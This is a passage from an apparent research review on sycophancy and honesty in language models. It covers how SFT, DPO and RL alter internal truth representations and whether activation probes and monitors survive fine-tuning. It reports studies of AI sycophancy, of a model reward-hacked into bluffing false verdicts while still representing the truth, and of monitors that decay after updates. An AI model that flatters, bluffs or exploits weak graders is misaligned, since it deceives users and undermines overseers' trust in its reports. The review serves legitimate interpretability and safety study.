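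Every base model already deferred to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made 200 comparisons between pairs of suggestions, and in 196 of them the same suggestion had more influence on both the base model and the released model trained from it. Post-training made the claims of a professor or the user considerably more influential in OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, but left their influence roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 family. Deference therefore barely changed in Llama 3.1, where Ying and colleagues found a clear change in geometry, and grew in Qwen 2.5, where the geometric change depended on the probe's penalty. This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, though two families are too few to establish a pattern.

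Post-training did add another kind of sycophancy. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released assistants gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of them. Ying's dataset contains no second message from the user, so it doesn't show how base models or assistants represent this behaviour.

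*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also suggests that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism rather than creating one. It compares the attention heads that retrieve the user's opinion and the answer in Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. Seven of the ten most important early heads and nine of the ten most important late heads were the same in both versions. The strongest early heads in the post-trained model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

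The answers in Ying's dataset may also not be lies. A professor's opinion is evidence, and an unsure model might reasonably change its answer. Llama 70B changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, more often when it was less confident. If the professor's opinion also changed what the model represented as true, the new answer would no longer contradict that representation, and a factual probe would be right not to flag it. A probe fitted on the sycophantic pairs could still succeed by detecting that the professor's answer differed from the model's first choice. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or with a probability above 0.5. This makes it less likely that such changes explain the whole result, but the professor's opinion can still change what a model represents as true when its first answer was correct.

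Their steering experiment doesn't settle the question either. In Llama 8B, they isolated one direction that separated true from false in every domain and others that each did so in only one. They added each direction to the model's activations as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer). On average, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, which made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which made the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered it even more. But no user had suggested an answer to these questions, so the experiment can't show whether that direction makes a model give in to a user's suggestion.

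Pandey (2026) provides more direct evidence against the explanation in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, using DPO to make two existing assistants less sycophantic. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model, but the AUROC of probes transferred between sycophancy and factual falsehood changed by less than 0.026. Training on unrelated preference pairs changed it by less than 0.002. Pandey used only 1,000 preference pairs and updated a small set of added weights, so full post-training may still affect the geometry.

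Pandey also disputes that sycophancy and falsehood have separate mechanisms. Across twelve models, 40% to 87% of the attention heads that responded most strongly to one also ranked among the strongest for the other. Probes fitted on sycophancy detected factual falsehoods with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the contrast with Ying's results to the type of probe, arguing that logistic regression also fits task-specific features, whereas a difference in means captures what the tasks share.

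A difference in labels may matter just as much. Pandey's sycophancy direction compares prompts in which the user's opinion is wrong with prompts in which it is right, before the model replies. It therefore reflects whether the user's claim is false, which is close to ordinary falsehood. Ying's labels mark whether the model abandons its earlier answer in its reply. A model could represent the user's mistake like any other false statement but represent its own decision to go along with it quite differently.

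### Different kinds of sycophancy

Results also depend on which examples of sycophancy researchers choose. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were hard to distinguish in early layers but diverged from about layer 10. Ying's pairs contrast roughly the same two kinds of agreement. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied models that replaced correct answers with incorrect ones, and found limited overlap between the direction for this behaviour and known truth directions. Pandey attributes that finding to differences in prompt format.

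Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether LLMs represent giving in on a fact the same way as giving in on an opinion. In each conversation, the assistant corrected a false claim or declined to take a side, and the user then pushed back. Baez and colleagues fitted probes to distinguish replies where the assistant gave in from replies where it held firm, using 500 of each for facts and 500 of each for opinions. The table gives the AUROC of each probe.

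| Model | Tested on | Probe fitted on facts | Probe fitted on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The difference-in-means directions for opinion and factual sycophancy were similar in Gemma, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, and largely separate in Llama, at −0.11. When used for steering in Llama, each direction also had more effect on its own kind of sycophancy. The opinion direction changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 59 percentage points, compared with 19 for the factual direction. The factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points, compared with 11 for the opinion direction. A loss of transfer from facts to sycophancy in Llama therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model separates sycophancy from truth in particular,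 because even the two kinds of sycophancy transfer poorly to each other.

The separation helps reduce sycophancy. With a single direction for all sycophancy, Baez and colleagues could cut Llama's sycophancy rate to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before too many replies became unusable. Adjusting two directions separately lowered the rates to 9% and 7%.

Other attempts to control sycophancy have located it in different places. Genadi and colleagues found that steering worked best in a few attention heads in the middle layers. *Belief Without Justification* traces the behaviour to one weight matrix in ten of eleven assistants, and reports that weakening the matrix's dominant component reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding sycophancy directions to neutral activations reproduced most of the behaviour, but removing them from sycophantic activations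 changed it by less than 7%, apparently because the model had other ways to produce the same reply. A direction that separates sycophantic from honest answers may therefore be enough to cause sycophancy even if the model doesn't normally rely on it, and post-training could move such a direction without changing how likely the model is to give in.

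## Do supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation change the geometry differently?

Training can make a model more sycophantic by changing how it represents sycophancy, or by changing how it uses an existing representation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry behind a behaviour, while preference optimisation mostly reweights it. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less sycophantic, and others to repeat themselves more or less. SFT moved the geometry about three times as far as DPO, but it also changed behaviour much more, so the experiments don't show that the choice of method made the difference.

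### What rewriting and reweighting mean

Wang and colleagues describe a behaviour with a formula that should hold approximately for internal states like those in their data:

P(behaviour) ≈ σ(βᵀz + τ), where z = Uᵀφ

φ is a list of the model's internal numbers, rescaled to be comparable. U picks out a few directions that form a subspace, much as two directions form a flat plane inside a room, and z is the model's position in that subspace. The weights β determine how strongly each coordinate of z pushes the model towards the behaviour, and τ is a constant threshold.

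Suppose the subspace has one direction, the model's position on it is 1, β is 2 and τ is −3. The probability of the behaviour is σ(−1), or 27%. Training could raise it to 73% by moving the position to 2, by raising β to 4, or by raising τ to −1. All three changes keep the same direction, and Wang and colleagues call them reweighting. Training could also change U by making a different direction carry the behaviour, which they call rewriting.

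The monkeys that learned to steer a cursor within an hour or two did something like reweighting, since they kept their familiar patterns of activity and used them for different movements. A monitor fitted on the base model might need only a new threshold after reweighting, but after rewriting it could be measuring the wrong direction.

Wang and colleagues found the sycophancy subspace using pairs of prewritten replies, one sycophantic and one truthful. They recorded neurons, the intermediate numbers each layer computes, over the passage that agreed with the user or corrected them. A classifier that gives most neurons a weight of zero selected 92 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons for sycophancy and 26 for repetition. The subspace consists of the directions that explain 90% of the variance among the selected neurons.

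Amplifying the repetition subspace made all 23 models in the study repeat themselves more, so that subspace does affect behaviour. The evidence that the other subspace represents sycophancy is less direct. High-variance directions do not necessarily separate sycophantic from truthful replies, and in the base Llama model the highest-variance direction had a cosine similarity of less than 0.2 with the classifier's direction. The labels also describe the replies, not what the model holds true. The selected neurons could therefore respond to flattering or agreeable wording rather than to sycophantic lying.

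### Measuring how far a subspace has moved

Cosine similarity compares two directions, and principal angles extend the comparison to two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. To find the next, researchers repeat the search using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace, and they continue until either subspace runs out of dimensions. If the columns of U₀ form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of U₁ do the same for the other, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of U₀ᵀU₁.

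Projector overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles. For two subspaces with k dimensions each,

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Suppose an activation has four numbers and the base model's subspace uses the first two. The table shows two changes that fine-tuning could make.

| Change to the subspace | Principal angles | Overlap | Mean angle |
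|---|---|---|---|
| The third number replaces the second | 0°, 90° | 0.5 | 45° |
| The first direction tilts halfway to the third number, and the second direction tilts halfway to the fourth | 45°, 45° | 0.5 | 45° |

Both rows have the same overlap and mean angle, but the consequences can be quite different. If only the first number distinguishes sycophantic from truthful replies, the change in the top row does no harm. But the old subspace is useless for telling them apart if only the third number now distinguishes them.

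Retention measures this by comparing how well the old and new subspaces separate the two kinds of reply in the fine-tuned model:

retention = separation in the base subspace / separation in the new subspace

Separation is the squared distance between the average positions of sycophantic and truthful replies, measured relative to the spread within each group. It equals (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ is the sycophantic average, μ₀ is the truthful average, and Σ is the covariance within each group. In the top row of the table, retention is 1 if only the first number separates the replies and 0 if only the third does. In the bottom row, retention is 0.5 if activations vary equally in every direction.

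Retention can be near 1 even if the best direction within the base subspace has changed. A value near 1 therefore means that a probe refit within that subspace would still work well, but a frozen probe might not.

Overlap also needs a baseline, because unrelated subspaces overlap by chance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama does addition, compares its overlaps with those of 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/D. Wang's reported distances imply that the sycophancy subspaces had about 29 dimensions, so the expected chance overlap in a space of 92 neurons would be about 0.32.

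### What the controlled experiments found

All the training runs started from the same Llama-3.1-8B base model. Some used SFT on either sycophantic or truthful replies, others used DPO with one kind preferred over the other, and a third group used SFT and then DPO. The repetition runs followed the same design. The sycophantic runs trained for sycophancy deliberately, whereas in training for helpfulness it appears as a side effect.

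After DPO from the base model, the mean overlap with the base subspace across both behaviours was 0.939 and the mean angle was 7.64 degrees. After SFT, they were 0.745 and 25.07 degrees. Applying DPO after SFT reduced the overlap further in all four cases. In the table, "more" and "less" mean that training encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The sycophancy score measures the model's preference for the sycophantic reply, and the repetition rate is based on repeated three-character strings.

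| Training | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: retention | Sycophancy: score | Repetition: overlap | Repetition: retention | Repetition: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, more | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| SFT, less | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| DPO, more | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| DPO, less | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| SFT then DPO, more | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
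| SFT then DPO, less | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The two SFT models differ by 0.32 in their sycophancy scores, while the two DPO models differ by only 0.04. The DPO model trained to repeat itself more had a slightly lower repetition rate than the one trained to repeat itself less. DPO alone therefore barely changed either behaviour, so its small effect on the geometry is unsurprising.

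The training settings help explain why. SFT used a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO's and ran for 120 or 360 steps on sycophancy, compared with 60 for DPO. With the optimiser that Wang and colleagues used, the learning rate roughly limits how far each weight can move in one step. Summed over all the steps, that limit is about 40 to 120 times as high for SFT as for DPO.

Wang and colleagues also show that the SFT and DPO subspaces separated early in training, but the difference in learning rates could still explain this. By the first saved SFT checkpoint for sycophancy, the summed learning rate was already about four times that of an entire DPO run. A fairer comparison would use SFT and DPO checkpoints with the same sycophancy score. Developers commonly use lower learning rates for DPO, so the experiments may still describe what tends to happen in practice.

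### How much of the movement is real?

Some of the small change after DPO probably comes from re-estimating the subspace. After six steps, when the learning rate had just finished rising from zero, the models trained towards and away from sycophancy had the same overlap with the base model, 0.950, and gave sycophantic replies the same probability, 0.355. Training in opposite directions had evidently not yet made them differ, but the measured overlap had already fallen by 0.05. It fell by only about 0.01 more over the remaining 54 steps.

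In the repetition results, DPO's measured changes may come from the classifier selecting one or two different neurons. The reported distances imply that these subspaces had 25 dimensions, and DPO's overlaps of 0.96 and 0.92 are exactly 24/25 and 23/25. The mean angles, 3.59 and 7.20 degrees, are almost exactly what one or two angles of 90 degrees would give if all the others were 0. This is the change in the top row of the earlier example. A classifier of this kind can easily switch between neurons that carry similar information. Fitting the subspace twice on different examples from the unchanged base model would measure the size of this effect.

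The movement after SFT is much larger, but for sycophancy it may partly reflect memorisation. Wang and colleagues took both the training replies and the replies used to measure the geometry from the same 3,480 pairs. The SFT run on truthful replies went through its data about 13 times, after which the model gave each token of those replies a typical probability of 78%, so its neurons may have responded differently because the text was familiar. Memorisation can't explain the repetition results as easily, because those SFT runs used at most about a tenth of a much larger dataset, and training and measurement had only a few prompts in common.

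"Rewriting" is a strong word for the movement after SFT, even if all of it is real. After SFT alone, the base subspace kept 81% to 97% of the separation. The lowest figure came from sycophancy training on truthful replies, where the separation was 17.7. If the scores are roughly normal, that separation corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.999, and 81% of it corresponds to 0.996, so a researcher could still read the distinction from the base subspace almost perfectly.

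The evidence for reweighting is no stronger. Wang and colleagues measured changes in the models' positions within the subspace and in how strongly steering along it affected behaviour. After DPO alone, both changes were usually modest, as was the change in geometry. They acknowledge that their results more directly support the claim that geometry is preserved than any particular kind of reweighting.

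DPO had larger effects when it followed SFT. In the run meant to reduce repetition, it lowered the probability of repetitive text from 0.92 to 0.60, although the measured repetition rate rose. The overlap with the base subspace fell from 0.71 to 0.60, and retention fell from 0.94 to 0.70, the lowest value in the study. DPO therefore seems to have changed the geometry in the case where it most clearly changed the model's probabilities.

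### Evidence from other comparisons

Unlike Wang's experiments, *RL's Razor* (2025) compares SFT and reinforcement learning on models that reached similar accuracy on a new task. It measures each model's similarity to the starting model with a variant of CKA that focuses on each example's nearest neighbours. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, so the amount learned does not explain every difference between training methods. However, the reinforcement learning used the model's own samples, unlike DPO on fixed pairs, and an overall similarity score can't show how the representation of honesty changed.

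Whether a method limits how far the model moves from its starting point may matter as much as whether it uses examples or preferences. DPO's formula includes such a limit, much like the penalty in RLHF, but ordinary SFT does not. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tested SFT with a penalty of this kind added. A stronger penalty generally reduced the unwanted changes in behaviour that SFT had caused. Without the penalty, the model's representations moved further from the original ones at every checkpoint, even when behaviour partly recovered. A return to honest answers would therefore not show that the representation had also returned to its original state.

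Preference methods also differ in how they affect the geometry. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares how six of them affect the way three model architectures represent the difference between preferred and rejected responses. DPO often rotated or weakened the relevant features and made the difference harder to decode. ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, often did the same. PPO, the algorithm traditionally used for RLHF, largely preserved the geometry, as did SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model. GRPO and KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad individually, tended to make the difference easier to decode. The effects varied somewhat between architectures.

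This conflicts with a general rule that preference optimisation preserves geometry. Wang and colleagues' results can't establish such a rule either, because the runs they checked all used DPO, even though they sometimes call their preference training "reward optimisation" or "RL".

Pandey's experiment is a better example of possible reweighting. DPO nearly eliminated sycophancy in a Mistral model but hardly affected how well probes transferred between sycophancy and factual falsehood. However, transfer would also stay the same if the sycophancy and falsehood directions had rotated together.

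Wang and colleagues also used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare the sycophancy subspaces of ten released assistants with those of their base models. The average canonical correlation was 0.75 for neuron values and 0.80 for the neurons' contributions to each layer's output. Across all pairs of models, including unrelated ones, the averages were 0.52 and 0.65. The representations in an assistant's sycophancy subspace are therefore structured much like those in its base model's. But invertible linear maps don't affect CCA, so these results don't show whether the subspace stayed in the same place.

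If sycophancy does move to a new subspace in ordinary assistants, the move is more likely to happen during SFT than during preference optimisation. SFT usually involves larger updates, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was already present by the end of SFT. Neither fact shows that learning by imitating examples is inherently more disruptive than learning from preferences.

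### How post-training spreads variance across dimensions

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured a more general property, the number of dimensions that a model's activations effectively use. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal component. The effective rank is

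effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten dimensions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one.

Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank through the training of Tülu 3.1, an assistant that other developers made from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. It rose throughout both SFT and DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. They suggest that DPO raises the effective rank because it trains the model to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, and similar contrastive training expands the representations of image models.

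DPO resembles SFT in these results but differs from it in Wang's experiments. Both findings can be right, because activations can spread into new dimensions while the few directions related to sycophancy stay where they are. Li's DPO stage also began from an SFT model rather than the base model.

Li and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning stage on competition mathematics to see how rank might relate to behaviour. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more problems than its DPO predecessor when each model had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. The researchers infer that the falling rank accompanies a narrower range of solutions. They describe their findings as primarily correlational, and a narrower range of solutions to mathematics problems is weak evidence of whether a model tells users the truth.

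Effective rank has the same problem with honesty as the measures of overall similarity. The earlier example, with nine large dimensions and a small one for honesty, has an effective rank of 9.3. Deleting the honesty dimension lowers it only to 9.0, while keeping honesty and raising the variance of one irrelevant dimension tenfold lowers it to 5.1. A rotation leaves it unchanged because it depends only on the amounts of variance, not their directions.

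In another of Li's experiments, removing the ten highest-variance directions from the activations of OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten directions lowered it to 15.5%. The information the model needed to answer correctly was mostly outside the directions that contribute most to the variance. A large change in effective rank could therefore leave a model's knowledge almost intact, and a small one could remove something important.

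## Can a model stop telling the truth while still representing it?

A model can learn to give false answers while its activations still separate true cases from false ones. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found this in a small model that reinforcement learning had led to give the same verdict on nearly every logic problem. A probe fitted before training could still rank the problems almost correctly, but its old cutoff misclassified more than half of the problems the model now got wrong. Researchers need to test probes in more than one way to tell whether training has removed information, moved it or left it unused.

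### Three tests of a probe

A refit probe shows whether some direction still separates true statements from false ones, and a frozen probe's AUROC shows whether the old direction still does. Researchers can also keep the frozen probe's cutoff to test whether a monitor already in use would still classify statements correctly.

Suppose a probe's scores average −2 for false statements and +2 for true ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a cutoff of 0, the probe classifies about 98% of each kind correctly, and its AUROC is 0.998. If fine-tuning raises every score by 3, the averages become +1 and +5. The AUROC stays at 0.998 because the scores keep their order, but with the old cutoff the probe now classifies 84% of false statements as true. Moving the cutoff to 3 restores the original accuracy.

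If only the false statements' scores rise by 3, the averages become +1 for false statements and +2 for true ones. The old cutoff still misclassifies 84% of false statements, but the AUROC falls to 0.76, and changing the cutoff can't raise it. The error rate at the old cutoff therefore doesn't show how well the old direction still separates true statements from false ones.

| Refit probe | Frozen probe's ranking | Frozen probe's old cutoff | What probably happened to the information |
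|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | It stayed in place |
| Works | Works | Fails | It stayed along the old direction, but the scores shifted |
| Works | Fails | Fails | It moved to another direction |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Training removed it, or put it in a form that this kind of probe can't detect |

If a model starts giving false answers after fine-tuning but a probe trained beforehand still works, later layers may no longer be using what the probe detects. Only an intervention such as steering can confirm this.

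### Paying for an answer that nobody can check

Bottman and Oblomkov studied a problem that arises when a program grades a model's answers. Code can pass its tests and still have bugs, so rewarding the verdict "correct" whenever the tests find nothing wrong also rewards that verdict on every faulty program the tests miss.

Their main experiments used a logic task in which the researchers always know the truth. Each problem consists of facts, rules such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and a goal that may or may not follow from them. The model answers "derivable" and gives a proof, or answers "underivable" and lists everything that does follow. Each underivable problem is a copy of a derivable one with one element of one rule changed, so the two have the same length and number of rules.

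A valid proof earns a reward of 1, and a valid list earns r. Answering "derivable" without a valid proof still earns b, which was 0.6, while an invalid list earns nothing. On an underivable problem, the model can therefore always get 0.6 by falsely answering "derivable", while the honest answer earns a reward only if the list is valid.

If the model gets a share p of its lists right, honest answers earn pr on average, so bluffing earns more when pr is less than b. The version of Qwen2.5-3B used in the main probe tests started with a p of 0.77, so when r was 0.62, its honest answers earned 0.48 on average. Bottman and Oblomkov used a form of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group with two bluffs and six honest answers, the average reward would be about 0.51. Each bluff would then score +0.09 and honest answers would average −0.03,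 so training would make bluffs more common.

Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the honest verdict on about 99% of underivable problems. In one run with these rewards, that share fell to 1% after 40 training steps. It ended at 1% or less in ten runs from this starting model. Six of the ten used a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability p, so writing better lists did not increase the reward.

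Honesty sometimes recovered even when bluffing earned more reward at first, because training with real checks also improved the model's lists. When honest answers initially earned 95% as much reward as bluffs, all four runs with real checks became less honest and then recovered, ending with 68–85% honest verdicts. Honesty collapsed in all four runs with random rewards.

### Does the bluffing model still represent the truth?

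Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the starting model's activations at the last token of each problem, before the model gives its verdict. They chose layer 27, where the probe was 99% accurate on held-out problems, and then applied that probe unchanged to the trained models.

| Measure | Ten collapsed runs | Runs that ended honest |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdicts on underivable problems | 0–1% | 68–100% |
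| Accuracy of refit probe | 97.5–98.8% | 97.5–99.6% |
| AUROC of frozen probe | 0.92–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Accuracy of frozen probe with old cutoff | 50.8–72.5% | 91–99.6% |

In the collapsed runs, the old cutoff misclassified 55–98% of underivable problems as derivable, the same mistake the model was making in its answers. Underivable problems averaged +2 to +13 in these runs, compared with −9 to −18 in the runs that ended honest. Their scores had moved towards those of derivable problems, much as in the example where only false statements' scores rise. But derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, and that gap was wide enough to preserve most of the ranking.

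Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represented the truth but no longer reported it. The matched problems support this, because length and number of rules can't explain the probe's success. But the starting model was honest on almost every problem, so its truth direction could also have been a direction for the answer it was about to give, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. A model trained to answer "derivable" every time might still favour that answer slightly less on underivable problems, and a probe that detected this would rank the problems correctly.

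A monitor could also use that difference, but the difference wouldn't show that the model represents truth separately from its answer. At layer 25, the frozen probe did even better, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all ten runs. This is consistent with the developing answer affecting the truth signal less in earlier layers, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation. Steering a collapsed model along the direction could show whether it still influences the model's verdict.

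The result was slightly weaker on problems with longer proofs. The probe was only 90% accurate before reinforcement learning, and its AUROC in the six collapsed runs was 0.90 to 0.95. All the probe results come from one 3-billion-parameter model on a synthetic task, and no humans rated its answers. Liang and colleagues found that RLHF can also make models more indifferent to truth, but their results don't show whether a frozen probe would have kept working.

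### Models that stop admitting ignorance

SFT can produce a similar gap between what probes detect and what a model writes. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions, and it became much worse at saying "I don't know". A probe refitted to the fine-tuned model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a high AUROC, as did a probe fitted to the original model and left unchanged. They conclude that the model still recognises the limits of its knowledge but has become worse at expressing them.

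The probes support a narrower conclusion because they are trained on labels for whether a question has an answer, not whether this model knows it. The test's unanswerable questions also contain false premises, so a probe could separate them from answerable ones by detecting that a question is odd.

Shi and colleagues also found that honesty rebounded after only 60 training updates on "I don't know" examples, which they take as a sign that the model's awareness had survived. However, much of the benefit could come from refusing more often. The training raised the average F1 score across five tests from 52.0 to 70.6. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. A model that refused every question would score 66.7 on a test split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions. The difference between refusal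 rates on unanswerable and answerable questions is more informative, because indiscriminate refusal can't raise it. That difference rose only from 31.1 to 33.4 percentage points.

Resetting selected neurons to their earlier weights, with a small correction, raised that difference to 42.6 points. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons raised it to 36.3. The selected neurons evidently mattered more than most. But restoring old weights can also bring back information that fine-tuning removed, so the frozen probe is better evidence that some information survived fine-tuning.

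### Still decodable, but along another direction

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found that a distinction could remain perfectly decodable while the direction carrying it changed considerably. Nabi compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by a third party with GRPO on school mathematics, and gave both models the same 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. Probes fitted separately on each model reached an AUROC of 1.00 at their best layers, but the difference-in-means directions before and after GRPO had an average cosine similarity of 0.453 across the 28 layers, with a low of 0.17 near layer 15.

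Some of that difference could arise without training, because several directions can separate the same examples perfectly. In the original model, the difference-in-means direction and the weights of a fitted probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.85. But this doesn't explain the whole change, since Nabi used the same method on both models and still got 0.453.

Nabi never applied the old probe to the new model, so the study doesn't show that it would fail. A cosine of 0.453 corresponds to 63 degrees. The original model's best direction was 99.75% accurate, which would put the two groups' averages about 5.6 standard deviations apart if scores were normally distributed. If activations also varied equally in every direction, a 63-degree rotation would reduce the separation along the old direction to 2.5 standard deviations and leave an AUROC of about 0.96. Real activations don't vary equally,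 so the actual AUROC could be higher or lower. Tsatsos likewise concluded from base and post-trained models that researchers should measure a probe's transfer directly instead of inferring it from the angle.

For the same prompt, the original and trained models' final-layer activations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49, so GRPO may have rotated many other directions by similar amounts. Nabi acknowledges that checking this would require a comparison with unrelated directions. The study covers one model with 0.6 billion parameters and has no honesty labels. A classifier that used only the prompts' vocabulary reached an AUROC of 0.991, so the probes may have been separating mathematics from trivia by their words. The result is therefore weak evidence about how GRPO affects honesty.

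### Repairing a probe without new labels

A frozen probe can become unreliable after limited fine-tuning. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two assistants, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. After fine-tuning that changed only a small set of added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of tests. Storing the original weights at lower precision had that effect in only 1.9% of tests.

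The damage depended heavily on the property being probed. Across all the updates, large falls occurred in 57% of tests for personal information but only 8% for telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The probe for unsafe requests mostly kept working even when Duan fine-tuned the models on refusal, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily disable a related probe. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes that read the model's responses and by 0.03 for those that read the prompt. This could matter for honesty, because a lie appears in the response.

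In most of these cases the information seems to have moved. Refit probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases where Duan tried them. Refitting requires labelled examples, but researchers can also repair a probe by running unlabelled texts through both models and finding a matrix A and a vector c such that

old activation ≈ A × new activation + c

They then apply the frozen probe to the converted activations. In the example where every score rises by 3, the conversion only has to subtract 3 from each score.

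Duan used a linear conversion of this kind to repair all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but recovery was often nearly complete. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the conversion restored their AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Pairing activations from mismatched texts made the probes worse, so the conversion depended on a real correspondence between the models.

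*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports faster decay in small models trained on synthetic stories. Probes for story details fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Conversions fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes' performance, and also worked between models trained from different random starting weights. Rotation alone recovered about half the loss in the cases Dingeto analysed in detail. The rest required stretching or shearing the space, so a comparison that allows only rotation, such as Procrustes distance, would miss part of the correspondence.

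In other experiments by Dingeto, models lost information during training. One experiment trained models to bring each activation closer to an incomplete reconstruction of it. Refit probes then lost accuracy too, although the models still predicted text equally well. Another started from a language model given extra training to make the presence of certain words easy to decode. After 2,000 steps of ordinary text prediction, the AUROC of refit probes fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.79–0.81, close to that of a model without the extra training. A conversion can't help when the new activations no longer contain the information in linear form.

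Neither Duan nor Dingeto tested a probe for honesty. Even a successful repair of one would need careful interpretation, because the conversion predicts the activation the old model would have produced for the same text. If fine-tuning changed what the model represents as true, the repaired probe might still classify statements by what the old model represented as true, and a researcher could mistake a sincere error for a lie.

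## Can sparse features show what fine-tuning added?

A probe can only find the property that its training labels describe, so a researcher who looks for a truth direction may miss other changes in how a fine-tuned model handles honesty. Sparse dictionaries need no labels. They break activations into thousands of recurring features, and researchers can then check which features changed. In one chat model, this method found features for users' false statements that seemed to be missing from the base model. But a feature that looks new may be an artefact of the method, or an old feature that the model now uses differently.

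### How a dictionary describes an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the decoder vector of one feature, each f is that feature's strength for the current token, and b is a fixed offset. An encoder computes the strengths from h, and nearly all of them are 0. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary so that the sum stays close to h while few features are active.

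Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and b is zero. The activation (3, 3) can be written as 3 times the first vector plus 3 times the second or, more sparsely, as 3 times the third. Real dictionaries are far larger. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used 65,536 features and let 100 of them be active for each token.

To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts in which it is strongest and describe what they have in common.

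### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for a base model and its chat version. Each feature has one strength, computed from both models' activations on the same text, but it has a separate decoder vector for each model. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base vector to nearly nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

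score = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

| Length in base model | Length in chat model | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Shared (0.4 to 0.6) |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Base-only (0 to 0.1) |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.975 | Chat-only (0.9 to 1) |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | None |

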